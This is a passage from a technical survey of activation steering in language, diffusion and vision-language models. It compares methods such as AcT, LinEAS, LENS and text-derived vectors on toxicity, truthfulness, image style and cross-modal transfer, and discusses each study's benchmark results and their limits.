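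2. For each entry, sort the source numbers and the target numbers, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line to the pairs. The line turns a value a into ωa + β.
3. Work through the layers in order, with the maps for earlier layers switched on, because a change in one layer alters the next.
4. During generation, replace a with (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β). At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the value moves all the way.

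Suppose an entry has the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source examples and 6, 8 and 10 on the target examples. The fitted line, 2a + 4, maps the source values exactly onto the target values. A difference of means, which is the special case ω = 1, would add 6 to each value and give 7, 8 and 9, which has the right average but too little spread. With λ = 0.5, AcT moves the value 1 halfway to 6, to 3.5.

The table shows results for two language models. The toxicity rows give the share of continuations of 1,000 prompts that were toxic, and the truthfulness rows give accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The numbers in brackets are the best λ for each method.

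| Test | Unsteered | Classifier directions | Mean shift | AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.74% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.56% (1) |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.60% (3) | 1.38% (1) | 1.35% (1) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | 21.1% | 24.5% (2) | 25.1% (1) | 26.0% (1) |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 30.1% (2) | 32.9% (1) | 33.2% (1) |

AcT lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Matching the spread in addition to the average made little difference in these tests, since a mean shift did about as well. It mattered more when Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B write about seven chosen concepts. With AcT, the concept was most common at λ ≈ 1, where a judge model detected it in 87% of sentences. At higher values, the concept became rarer and the text worse. The peak was at λ ≈ 2.5 for a mean shift and λ ≈ 5 for classifier directions.

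For images, AcT was used to steer Stable Diffusion XL and Flux.1 towards six styles, such as anime and watercolour, using prompts with and without style tags. At a steering strength of λ = 1, the share of Stable Diffusion XL pictures that a CLIP classifier recognised as being in the style rose from about 12% to 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. AcT also removed pink elephants, white bears and gorillas, which image generators often draw even when the prompt says to leave them out, and it damaged the rest of the picture less than classifier directions did.

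### Whether the same strength means the same thing

In one sense, λ = 1 means the same thing for text and images in AcT, because every entry moves the full distance given by its fitted line. Classifier directions have no such reference point, and their best λ for styles was 2 in Stable Diffusion XL and 1 in Flux.1. But finding that AcT works best at λ = 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its scale is meant to end there, and a best value at the end of a scale can mean that the effect was still growing. The concept test on Gemma is more convincing because it tried values above 1 and found a peak.

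Chrabąszcz and colleagues got much worse results when they used AcT to prevent unsafe pictures. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that still produced an unsafe picture, then the CLIP score on ordinary prompts (higher is better). Each row uses the best settings they found, and in some cases these apply steering only when an activation resembles an unsafe one.

| Method | Z-Image (diffusion) | Infinity (autoregressive) |
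|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9%, 0.35 | 31.7%, 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 9.6%, 0.34 | 12.2%, 0.32 |
| AcT at a quarter of full strength | 2.6%, 0.22 | 2.6%, 0.16 |
| Their own method, CAT | 7.0%, 0.33 | 4.8%, 0.32 |

Even at a quarter of full strength, AcT made ordinary pictures match their prompts much less well. This may be partly because Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied the map to the average activation and added the same shift at every position, whereas the original method changes each position according to its own values. A strength of 1 is therefore comparable between implementations only if the rest of the method is the same.

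Their results also cover two image generators in the same row of the two-by-two table, Z-Image and Infinity. Of the methods in the table above, AcT did the most damage in both, and CAT, which replaces the straight lines with a small neural network, gave the best balance in both. The generators differed in where steering worked. Steering only the text-processing part reduced unsafe pictures to 2.2% in Z-Image but only to 30.4% in Infinity. The generation process isn't the only possible reason for this difference, because the two models also have different architectures and the tests used different steering strengths.

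*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) also used one strength scale for both modalities. Its method switches one concept to another, and a strength of 1 is meant to be a full switch. At a strength of 5, switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B reduced the toxicity score by 24%, while switching violence to peace in Stable Diffusion XL reduced the violence score by 94%. Ordinary steering at the same strength lowered the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 in text, but only from 51.5 to 50.4 in images. The concepts, scores, type of layer and generation process also differ between the two tests, so these results don't show that text is more fragile.

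### LinEAS and later methods

AcT fits each layer's map without accounting for how the change affects later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), which uses the same kind of map, ωa + β for each entry, but trains the maps for all layers together. At each layer, LinEAS sorts the steered source values and the target values, then sums the squared differences between them. Gradient descent reduces the total over all layers. An optional penalty leaves most entries unchanged.

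With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxicity more than AcT in three of four language models. The difference was large only in Gemma 2 2B, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.0% to 0.7% with LinEAS and to 1.6% with AcT. In Qwen 7B, changing about 1% of the entries worked about as well as changing all of them. Training LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for AcT.

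The larger gain was in combining concepts. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a separate map for each concept, such as "elephant" or "football", then applied two at once. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of texts with AcT and 19% with LinEAS, even though AcT was better at adding a single concept (82% against 73%). How well two steering effects combine therefore depends partly on how the maps are fitted.

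LinEAS was also tested on image styles. Ten people compared pictures steered with LinEAS, AcT and classifier directions, and chose the LinEAS picture 63% of the time. But the image generator, DMD2, ran in a single denoising step, and the two generators in the AcT tests used only four. So the evidence that one method suits both modalities comes from diffusion models with little or no denoising sequence to complicate steering.

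No later method has clearly replaced AcT or LinEAS. Much of the later work drops the assumption that one linear function per entry is enough. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) introduced CHaRS, which is based on the idea that a concept can take more than one form. According to *One Vector or Many?* (2026), CHaRS clusters the activations of both sets and works out how to move the source clusters onto the target ones. CAT and the method in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) are non-linear approaches for image generators. MidSteer keeps a linear map but lets the entries influence one another. Gaintseva and colleagues compared it with ordinary steering and an older method for erasing concepts, but not with AcT or LinEAS.

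### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model typically starts with every word masked and fills in the text over many steps, working on all positions in parallel. Zhou and colleagues steered the sentiment, topic and style of such text by raising 20 SAE features for each attribute. They found that the usual approach of applying the same strength at every denoising step wastes much of the intervention, because a model settles different attributes at different times. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their growth 2% of the way through denoising, while sentiment features reached that point at 23%.

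Steering at the wrong time can do damage without having much effect. Suppose a topic responds to steering at only one of four steps, and damage grows with the square of the strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small strengths in ordinary language models. Steering at all four steps then does four times as much damage as steering at the right one, for the same effect.

Zhou and colleagues instead divide the denoising steps into blocks and measure how much an attribute's features grow in each block when the model runs without steering. They then steer at full strength in the block with the most growth and proportionally less in the others. In MDLM, 71% of the growth for topic occurs in the first of eight blocks. If the remaining growth were split equally among the other seven, each would get about 6% of full strength.

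The table gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the intended attribute, followed by a judge model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means | SAE, same strength throughout | SAE, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 69.9%, 1.34 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.1%, 2.12 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 52.8%, 3.41 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
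| DREAM | 30.8%, 3.75 | 95.5%, 2.96 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

The schedule helped most clearly in MDLM, where it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 86 to 60 (46 without steering) and left control almost the same. In SEDD and LLaDA, some of the improvement in fluency may come from weaker steering. Zhou and colleagues found that the schedule gave better text in 82% of cases when they compared settings with equal control, but more control in only 47% when they compared settings with equal quality.

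The claim that steering at every step fails doesn't hold for DREAM, where a plain difference of means gave more fluent text than either SAE method, with only slightly less control. DREAM started from an autoregressive model's weights before its diffusion training, and its features all emerge in the last quarter of the diffusion process. So diffusion alone doesn't determine when steering works.

Timing also matters in ordinary language models. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering every token equally can make a model repeat a word, and that gradually weakening the steering over the reply reduces the problem. For image diffusion, *SHIFT* reuses one set of vectors at every step, while *Steering Fields* (2026) argues that the best direction may change as the noise becomes a finished picture. The success of *SHIFT* is consistent with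 the work of Zhou and colleagues, who also keep the features fixed and vary only the strength. Timing may matter more in masked text because a model such as MDLM can't change a word after filling it in, whereas an image model can adjust every patch until the end.

### What a fixed method can and cannot show

Using one method on text and images shows whether it can work on both, and rules out the choice of method as the reason for a difference. But if the models also generate differently, the comparison can't show whether the modality or the generation process caused the difference. Using one method can also make a model look harder to steer than it is. On MDLM, for example, SAE features gave more control and better text than a difference of means.

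Comparisons that hold either the modality or the generation process fixed are more informative. Zeng and colleagues generated text and images token by token from the same weights, and the two still needed very different steering strengths, so the choice between autoregression and diffusion can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues studied only text, but they didn't run the same experiment on autoregressive models, so the table has no direct comparison for their result.

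The training objective matters too. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different objectives, and their SAE features had an average similarity of only 0.08. MDLM's features were more similar (0.23) to those of DREAM, which is 56 times as large but has a related objective. One model per cell would therefore not be enough to separate the effects of modality and generation process. A convincing test would steer the same concepts in several models in each of the four cells, and choose the best time to steer each one before comparing results.

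## Steering how a vision-language model sees an image

Several groups have tried to change a vision-language model's answers about pictures using steering vectors computed from text alone, and their results seem to conflict. Zeng and colleagues instead studied transfer between generated text and generated images.

### How a picture enters a language model

Most vision-language models join an image encoder, such as CLIP's, to an existing language model. A small network called a projector converts each of the encoder's activations into a vector as long as the language model's token vectors. In the three models that Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a 448-by-448-pixel image becomes 256 tokens of 3,584 to 4,096 numbers each. The language model then processes the image and question tokens as one sequence.

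The projector can be very simple. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector in nine combinations of encoder and language model. They compared each image token with the language model's activations on words in about three million captions. A judge model rated the closest matches as fitting the picture for 68% of image tokens, averaged over these nine models and six existing ones. The figure was 32% when they compared image tokens with the language model's input embeddings (its fixed starting vectors for single words) and 24% when they used its output weights.

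Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input most resembled text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, where the model has already combined each word with its context. A vector taken from an isolated word at an early layer may therefore match image tokens in that layer poorly. They did not study how these similarities affect the model's answers.

A text steering vector can work on pictures even though text and image tokens still lie largely apart (the modality gap), because a difference of means cancels whatever its two averages share. Transfer depends on whether a concept shifts activations in similar directions in both modalities. Suppose the average activations are (10, 0, 1) for sentences without cats, (10, 0, 3) for sentences about cats, (0, 10, 1) for pictures without cats and (0, 10, 3) for pictures of cats. Both modalities then give the steering vector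 (0, 0, 2). If pictures of cats averaged (0, 12, 1) instead, the image vector would be (0, 2, 0), at right angles to the text vector, although the gap would be about as wide.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, measured how the separation between modalities changes with depth. They divided the activations at each of three layers into 8,192 clusters and called a cluster mixed if each modality made up less than 80% of it.

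| Model | Mixed clusters, early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (layers 8, 16 and 29) | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL (layers 9, 18 and 27) | 464 | 61 | 128 |

LLaVA-1.5 receives the image only at its input and gradually mixes visual and text information. Qwen3-VL also receives visual features at several early layers, which may be why it mixes the two kinds of information early, separates them again and partly recombines them near the end. Even where mixing peaks, fewer than 6% of the clusters in either model are mixed.

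### Class names that fail on pictures

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure of text vectors. They first built vectors from pictures, using LLaVA-NeXT and 50 random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they averaged the image-token activations for each class and subtracted the source class's average from the target class's. They added the result to every image token of a picture from the source class, then asked the model questions about the picture. A judge model rated the answers for coherence and for how close they came to the target class.

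The image-derived vectors worked, and the new descriptions kept parts of the original scene. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. As they steered a picture of a chicken more strongly, the model described a roast chicken and then a pizza. Savietto and colleagues got similar results with colours in other models. They took colour vectors from pictures of simple shapes and applied them to photographs, replacing each image token's component along "red" with an equal component along "blue". Qwen2.5-VL then described a red rose as blue.

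Rajaram and colleagues also made two kinds of vector from the class names alone. For one, they took the difference between the model's output weights for the two names. For the other, they ran the names through the language model and took the difference between their activations at the layer they wanted to steer. Neither kind did better than random vectors.

Their explanation is that the model may have finished using the image tokens by the time those tokens resemble text. Human raters found that SAE features with the same meaning in text and pictures were more common in later layers, but the image-derived vectors had the most effect in early ones. Setting every image token to zero after layer 12 also hardly changed the coherence of the answers.

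The zeroing test is weaker evidence than the steering results, because a description can be coherent and still describe the wrong picture. Testing the descriptions for accuracy might show that the model still takes some details from the image tokens after layer 12.

### Benchmark gains from a text-only model

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more positive conclusion in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took vectors from the text-only language model that each vision-language model was built on. To make a vector for spatial relationships, they averaged the activations on words that express them in a small set of sentences, then subtracted the average on other words in the same sentences. They also tried linear classifiers and SAE features.

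They tested the vectors on CV-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. They used 500 to 600 questions per task to choose the layer and steering strength, and 150 others for the final test. The table shows accuracy with the difference-of-means vectors.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Question tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
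| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

The largest gain, 7.3 percentage points (11 of 150 questions), came from steering only the question's tokens in PaliGemma2-3B. On average, steering the question tokens raised spatial accuracy by 6.0 points, while steering the image tokens raised it by 1.8. Counting accuracy improved slightly more with image tokens, but the largest of these gains was four questions. With 150 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the gains from steering image tokens could easily be noise.

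Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in the abstract of the final version that the difference of means produced gains of up to 7.3 points on spatial questions and 3.3 points on counting. In the 2025 results, the 3.3-point gain on counting came from SAE features, and the difference of means gained at most 2.7 points.

Better answers don't necessarily mean the model sees the picture differently. Gan and colleagues found that a vector for attributes such as colour also improved spatial accuracy, so some of the benefit may be general. The largest gain on any dataset is also hard to interpret. Steering raised Idefics3's counting accuracy on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, from 59.8% to 94.0%, but the unsteered model had scored 66.5% on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder. Something other than poor vision, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its CLEVR score, and a counting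 vector could have fixed that. Gan and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts, but a comparison with random vectors would have better tested whether the direction mattered.

A small demonstration from the same study is more relevant to the dispute. Gan and colleagues gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange picture and added an SAE feature for "red", learned from text, to its image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The demonstration covers only one kind of picture and one concept, but in this case adding a text-derived direction to the image tokens changed the model's answer about the image.

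### Moving a task instead of an object

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, transferred a task from text to a picture. They gave a model five text examples of the task, such as "Greece : Athens" for naming capitals, and recorded its activation at the final colon. They then gave it a picture of another country's flag, followed by a colon, and replaced the activation at that colon with the recorded one. If the transfer worked, the model named that country's capital.

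The table shows accuracy in one of their models, Idefics2, averaged over six tasks involving countries, animals and foods.

| Source of the task vector | Picture as the query | Text as the query |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples | 51% | 65% |
| Image examples | 31% | 42% |

Vectors from text examples did better than vectors from image examples on both kinds of query. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model must recognise each picture before it can work out the task. Without an example or vector, the model was right on 1% of pictures. Putting the text examples in the prompt raised this to 18%, compared with 51% for the text-derived vector. With the examples in the prompt, the model often just described the picture or copied from the examples.

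Task vectors from the text-only language model behind Idefics2 worked just as well on pictures, at 52%. The two models' task vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs.

This doesn't contradict Rajaram and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues left the image tokens unchanged and replaced an activation at a text token, after the model had processed the image. In the same middle layer, activations at that position cluster by task, whereas activations for the example images and words cluster by modality. A task can therefore transfer between modalities without the activations at the image tokens having to resemble those for text.

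### Text-derived emotions at image tokens

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They computed vectors for six emotions from written stories and, separately, from pictures of faces and emotional scenes. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over many examples and subtracted the average across all six emotions. They also removed directions along which the activations for neutral examples varied.

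They then added the vectors to every image token while three models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, processed images of new faces. They did this at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each network, with each vector half as long as an average activation there. In Qwen3-VL, image-derived vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. They lowered the log-probabilities of the other five emotions by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Vectors from stories had similar effects to the image-derived ones in all three models.

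The steering was also fairly specific. In a separate test on Qwen3-VL, emotion vectors changed the reported emotion for 47% of faces but the reported gender for only 2%.

The text vectors had stronger effects than one would expect from their cosine similarities with image vectors for the same emotion, which were only 0.15 to 0.31. This overlap is modest but well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. It can be enough if it lies in the part that later layers use. Suppose those layers respond only to a direction r. If an image vector is 0.5r plus 0.87 units of a picture-specific direction, and a text vector is 0.5r plus 0.87 units of a text-specific direction, their cosine is only 0.25, but both have exactly the same effect.

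Xing and colleagues also found evidence that the text and image vectors share a structure. They rotated the text vectors to line up with the image vectors for five emotions, then applied the same rotation to the sixth. For most sets of pictures, this raised the cosine similarity between the sixth emotion's text and image vectors to between 0.29 and 0.53. The rotation worked less well for one set of faces, where the image vectors for disgust and happiness were unusually close. The match between modalities can therefore be weaker for some sets of pictures than others, even with the same model and emotion.

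Adding a vector half as long as the activation to every image token is a large change, which leaves some doubt about what happened inside the models. The change might affect later layers even if they normally take little information from those tokens. However, Xing and colleagues showed that removing the emotion directions made the model worse at recognising emotions, which suggests that it normally uses those directions.

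### Moving activations towards a local cluster

Kachko and colleagues tried to steer without a single vector for every input. Their method, LENS, moves each activation x towards the centre μ of a chosen cluster:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

At α = 0.5 the activation moves halfway to the centre, so in the cat example a picture activation of (0, 10, 1) steered towards a text cluster at (10, 0, 3) becomes (5, 5, 2). This adds some of the concept, but it also moves the activation halfway across the modality gap and halves whatever distinguished the original picture. Adding a difference of means would change neither the gap nor the picture's other content.

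At each layer, they chose 50 clusters of mostly text activations and 50 of mostly image activations. A judge model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and they combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean. The table shows median scores at layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, using the best strength for each cluster.

| Tokens steered | Kind of target cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 1.307 |
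| Image | Text | 1.244 |
| Text | Image | 0.921 |

In a layer with no mixed clusters, steering image tokens toward text clusters worked almost as well as steering them toward image clusters. Steering can therefore transfer across modalities despite a wide modality gap. In both models, image clusters usually worked better as targets in the early layers and text clusters in the middle layers. This is consistent with image tokens becoming more text-like in deeper layers, though Kachko and colleagues leave the cause open.

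For comparison, they computed a steering vector for each concept from text, as the difference in mean activations between 72 sentences that mentioned the concept and 72 neutral ones. In the test with image tokens and image clusters, this vector scored 0.094 and an SAE built for vision-language models scored 0.227, compared with 1.307 for LENS. In human ratings of 80 outputs from both models, LENS had a median of 1.64, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other two methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt did nearly as well as LENS, at 1.43.

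Kachko and colleagues tested steering with LENS on a plain grey picture, which is easier than changing how the model sees a real photograph. The picture had no dog or building to overwrite, and erasing its original activations removed little information. Their result shows that text clusters can introduce a concept at image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues set a harder test, in which their vectors had to replace the object in a photograph.

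### Which explanations fit

| Study | How it used text | Where it intervened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Class names | Image tokens, LLaVA-NeXT | No better than random |
| Kachko and colleagues, comparison method | Average over sentences | Image tokens, LLaVA-1.5 | Almost no effect |
| Kachko and colleagues, LENS | Centres of text clusters | Image tokens, LLaVA-1.5 | Strong effect on a grey picture |
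| Gan and colleagues, CV-Bench | Average over words in sentences | Question, image or both | Spatial gains mostly from the question |
| Gan and colleagues, colours | SAE feature | Image tokens, PaliGemma2-10B | Reported colour changes |
| Luo and colleagues | Examples of a task | Text token after the picture | Task transfers |
| Xing and colleagues | Average over stories | Image tokens, three newer models | Similar to image-derived vectors |

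Differences in which tokens were steered explain much of the apparent conflict. The largest spatial gains on CV-Bench and all of the task transfers came from changing text tokens, which Rajaram and colleagues didn't steer. In a model that processes the picture before the question and lets tokens draw only on earlier ones, steering the question can't alter the image tokens, only how the model uses them. Idefics3 reads its input in order, and it gained twice as much on spatial questions from steering the question as from steering the picture. PaliGemma2 lets the picture and question influence each other, so the distinction is less clear there.

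The measure of success matters for the same reason. A model can improve on a spatial benchmark because it attends more to the relevant relationship, even if it still reports the same objects. But greater attention doesn't explain the results of Xing and colleagues, whose text vectors, applied at the image tokens, changed the probabilities of particular answers about a face.

The class-name vectors may plausibly have failed because they were built from single words instead of averages. Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens resemble words in context much more than isolated word embeddings fits this explanation. Averaging isn't sufficient, though, because the sentence-based vectors in LLaVA-1.5 failed too. Those vectors may have been poor because Kachko and colleagues inserted automatically written labels into their sentence templates, such as "Polar bears are consistently activated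 across diverse visual and textual contexts". Cleaner sentences about polar bears might have done better.

Less evidence supports the idea that objects are inherently harder to transfer than skills or emotions. The clusters Kachko and colleagues found include objects, and text clusters worked well on image tokens. Still, none of these studies compared objects with emotions or skills using the same model, layer and method.

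The kind of model may matter more. The two clear failures to steer image tokens with a text-derived direction were both in LLaVA models, while the successes with colours and emotions were in other families. In LLaVA-NeXT, steering image tokens worked less well in deeper layers, whereas Xing and colleagues steered successfully two-thirds of the way through their models. The families also differ in how images enter the network, as the early mixing in Qwen3-VL shows. Architecture is a strong candidate for the cause, but this isn't established, because the studies that used different models also used different concepts and vectors.

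To separate these explanations, one could repeat the ImageNet experiment in both LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, using vectors averaged over many ordinary sentences about each class. If the vectors worked in both models, the original class-name vectors were probably the problem. If they worked only in Qwen3-VL, the difference between the models would be the better explanation. The results of Krojer and colleagues also suggest taking the text vector from a middle layer and adding it to image tokens in an early one.

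## Moving a vector between text and image generation in one model

The vision-language experiments above only measured text output. A stricter test is whether a vector taken from text can change generated images, and vice versa. This test requires a single model that generates both, because a separate language model and image generator have different weights, so the same direction means different things in each.

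Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate both text and images token by token from shared weights. The researchers could add the same vector to either kind of token. If a vector fails to transfer between text and images in these models, the cause can't be separate weights or diffusion.

The three models turn images into tokens differently. UniAR's image tokens come from an image encoder aligned with language, so they carry information about an image's meaning. Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens trained to reconstruct pixels.

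### Four ways to use a vector

Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts, each with two poles: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size, depth (far or near), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red). For each concept they made 100 matched pairs of sentences and 100 matched pairs of pictures. The sentences in each pair differ only at the end, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the vector comes from the activations at the last token.

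Each pair of pictures started from a generated neutral scene, which an image-editing model pushed towards each pole while keeping everything else the same. Every pair was inspected, and the fewer than 5% that had failed were redone. The image vector comes from activations averaged over all the tokens of a picture.

Each vector is a difference of means, scaled to length one. Zeng and colleagues applied each vector to the modality it came from and to the other one, giving four settings: text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. They steered at four neighbouring layers (eight in Emu3.5, which is about twice as deep), placed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the network. They steered every generated token in both images and text. For text, they also steered the words in the prompt that name the subject.

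The AI judge described earlier, which Zeng and colleagues checked against three human reviewers on 320 pairs, compared each steered output with an unsteered one. Plotting the judge's concept rate against steering strength gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC), scaled to run from 0 to 1, summarises how well a vector works across all the strengths tested. The recovery ratio then compares the transferred vector with the native one:

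- Recovery on images = AUC(text to image) / AUC(image to image)
- Recovery on text = AUC(image to text) / AUC(text to text)

A ratio of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one, and 0 means that it does nothing.

### Transfer in both directions

The table shows recovery for each concept, averaged over the three models and three layer ranges. The concepts that transfer best from images to text come first.

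| Concept | Text to image | Image to text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Position | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Overall mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Emotion vectors transfer equally well in both directions on average, while size vectors transfer well only from text to images. Position vectors hardly transfer at all, but most native position vectors are weak too. Zeng and colleagues excluded cases where the native vector's AUC was below 0.2, which left only two of the nine combinations of model and layers for position in each direction.

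A recovery above 1 is more likely to result from a weak native image vector than from a text vector that suits pictures better. At the middle layers, the average AUC for image-to-image steering was 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. A text vector with an AUC of 0.60 would have a recovery of 0.72 against UniAR's average and 1.40 against Liquid's, for the same effect on the pictures.

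An AUC near 0.4 is also hard to interpret. If steering changed pictures visibly but at random, a judge that always picked one of the two outputs would still be right about half the time. As a second check, Zeng and colleagues used a learned measure of image similarity to test whether a steered picture was closer to a happy or a sad version of the same scene. On a scale from 0 to 100, most concepts shifted clearly in UniAR but by only a few points in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

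Results by model show where the difference between the two directions comes from.

| Model | Layers | Text to image | Image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Early | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | Middle | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| UniAR | Late | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Emu3.5 | Late | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Early | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | Middle | 1.29 | 0.39 |
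| Liquid | Late | 1.24 | 0.91 |

UniAR has almost no asymmetry. In the other two models, poor image-derived vectors could produce the whole asymmetry, because their AUC is the denominator of recovery on images and the numerator of recovery on text. Suppose text-derived vectors had an AUC of 0.6 on both modalities and image-derived vectors had 0.4 on both. Recovery would be 1.5 on images and 0.67 on text, even though neither kind of vector performed worse in the other modality.

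A rough calculation can separate a vector's quality from the loss caused by moving it. If a moved vector's AUC is its quality times a fixed share that survives the move, multiplying the two recovery ratios cancels the qualities and leaves the square of that share. The average ratios give a share of about 0.83 for UniAR, 0.84 for Emu3.5 and 0.82 for Liquid. AUC has a ceiling and isn't really a product of this kind, so these near-identical figures shouldn't be taken too literally. They do suggest that Emu3.5 and Liquid have worse image vectors, not that transfer is harder in one direction.

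It is less clear why those vectors are worse. Noise partly explains it for emotion and position, where vectors computed from random halves of the picture pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to 0.84 in these two models. For the other concepts the similarity was at least 0.91, so the vectors were consistent but still weak. They may capture how a concept looks but not what makes the model draw it, like the language-model directions that detect a concept but fail to control it.

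### How far text and images can be pushed

Recovery compares each vector over its own range of strengths. Zeng and colleagues set these ranges by raising α until the strongest one or two settings on each side gave incoherent text or broken pictures.

| Model | Largest α in text | Largest α in images, image vector | Largest α in images, text vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Emu3.5 | 25 | 1.5 | 5 |
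| Liquid | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On pictures, the strength range for text vectors was 1.5 to 3.3 times as wide as for image vectors. A recovery of 1 therefore doesn't mean the two are equally efficient. The text vector may need to be much stronger to have the same effect, and it can be, because it does less damage per unit of strength.

These ranges also let us compare steering strength relative to the size of the activations, as suggested earlier. In UniAR, text and image activations have nearly the same length, so text tolerated a push about seven times as large as images did when both used text vectors. Text activations are about three times as long as image activations in Liquid and 19 times as long in Emu3.5. After adjusting for length, text still tolerated about six times as much as images in Liquid, but images tolerated about four times as much as text in Emu3.5. So neither modality is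 consistently more fragile, even among models that generate both in the same way. These estimates are crude because the ranges end somewhere past the point of breakdown and an image has many more steered tokens than a short reply.

The trade-off between effect and quality is sharper in text than in images, relative to the range of strengths tested for each. In text, the concept rate peaks at about 0.4 of the largest strength tested, where fluency is about three-quarters of its unsteered level. Beyond that, fluency collapses and the concept rate falls. In images, at 0.6 of the largest strength, the concept rate is already above 90% of its maximum and coherence is still about 90% of its unsteered level. Coherence then declines gradually while the concept rate keeps rising.

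The same judge model gives both quality scores, but one measures grammar and sense while the other measures faults such as malformed hands and merged objects. The difference between a collapse and a gentle decline is therefore more informative than the difference between 75% and 90%. Text quality may collapse because a few bad words make the following words worse. But these image generators also build on their earlier tokens, so sequential generation can't be the whole explanation. A picture may remain recognisable with more bad tokens than a sentence can.

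Transferred vectors damaged quality about as much as native ones, except that in Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors at middle strengths made text less fluent than text vectors did. These were also the two models in which image vectors steered poorly.

### Separate regions, similar directions

Zeng and colleagues found that UniAR doesn't have similar activations for happy pictures and happy sentences, which would be one reason for a vector to transfer between them. In the model's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures is 53 times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. For the other concepts, the ratio is between 7 and 40. This wide modality gap in a model with shared weights fits the distinction in *TorchUMM* (2026) between a unified architecture and an aligned representation space. *The Narrow Gate* reports that text and image activations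 are more separated in models trained from scratch to generate both modalities than in models adapted from a language model.

Text and images share the direction of the difference between the poles. The table shows the cosine similarity between text and image vectors at the middle layers. For two random directions, it would usually be within about 0.04 of zero.
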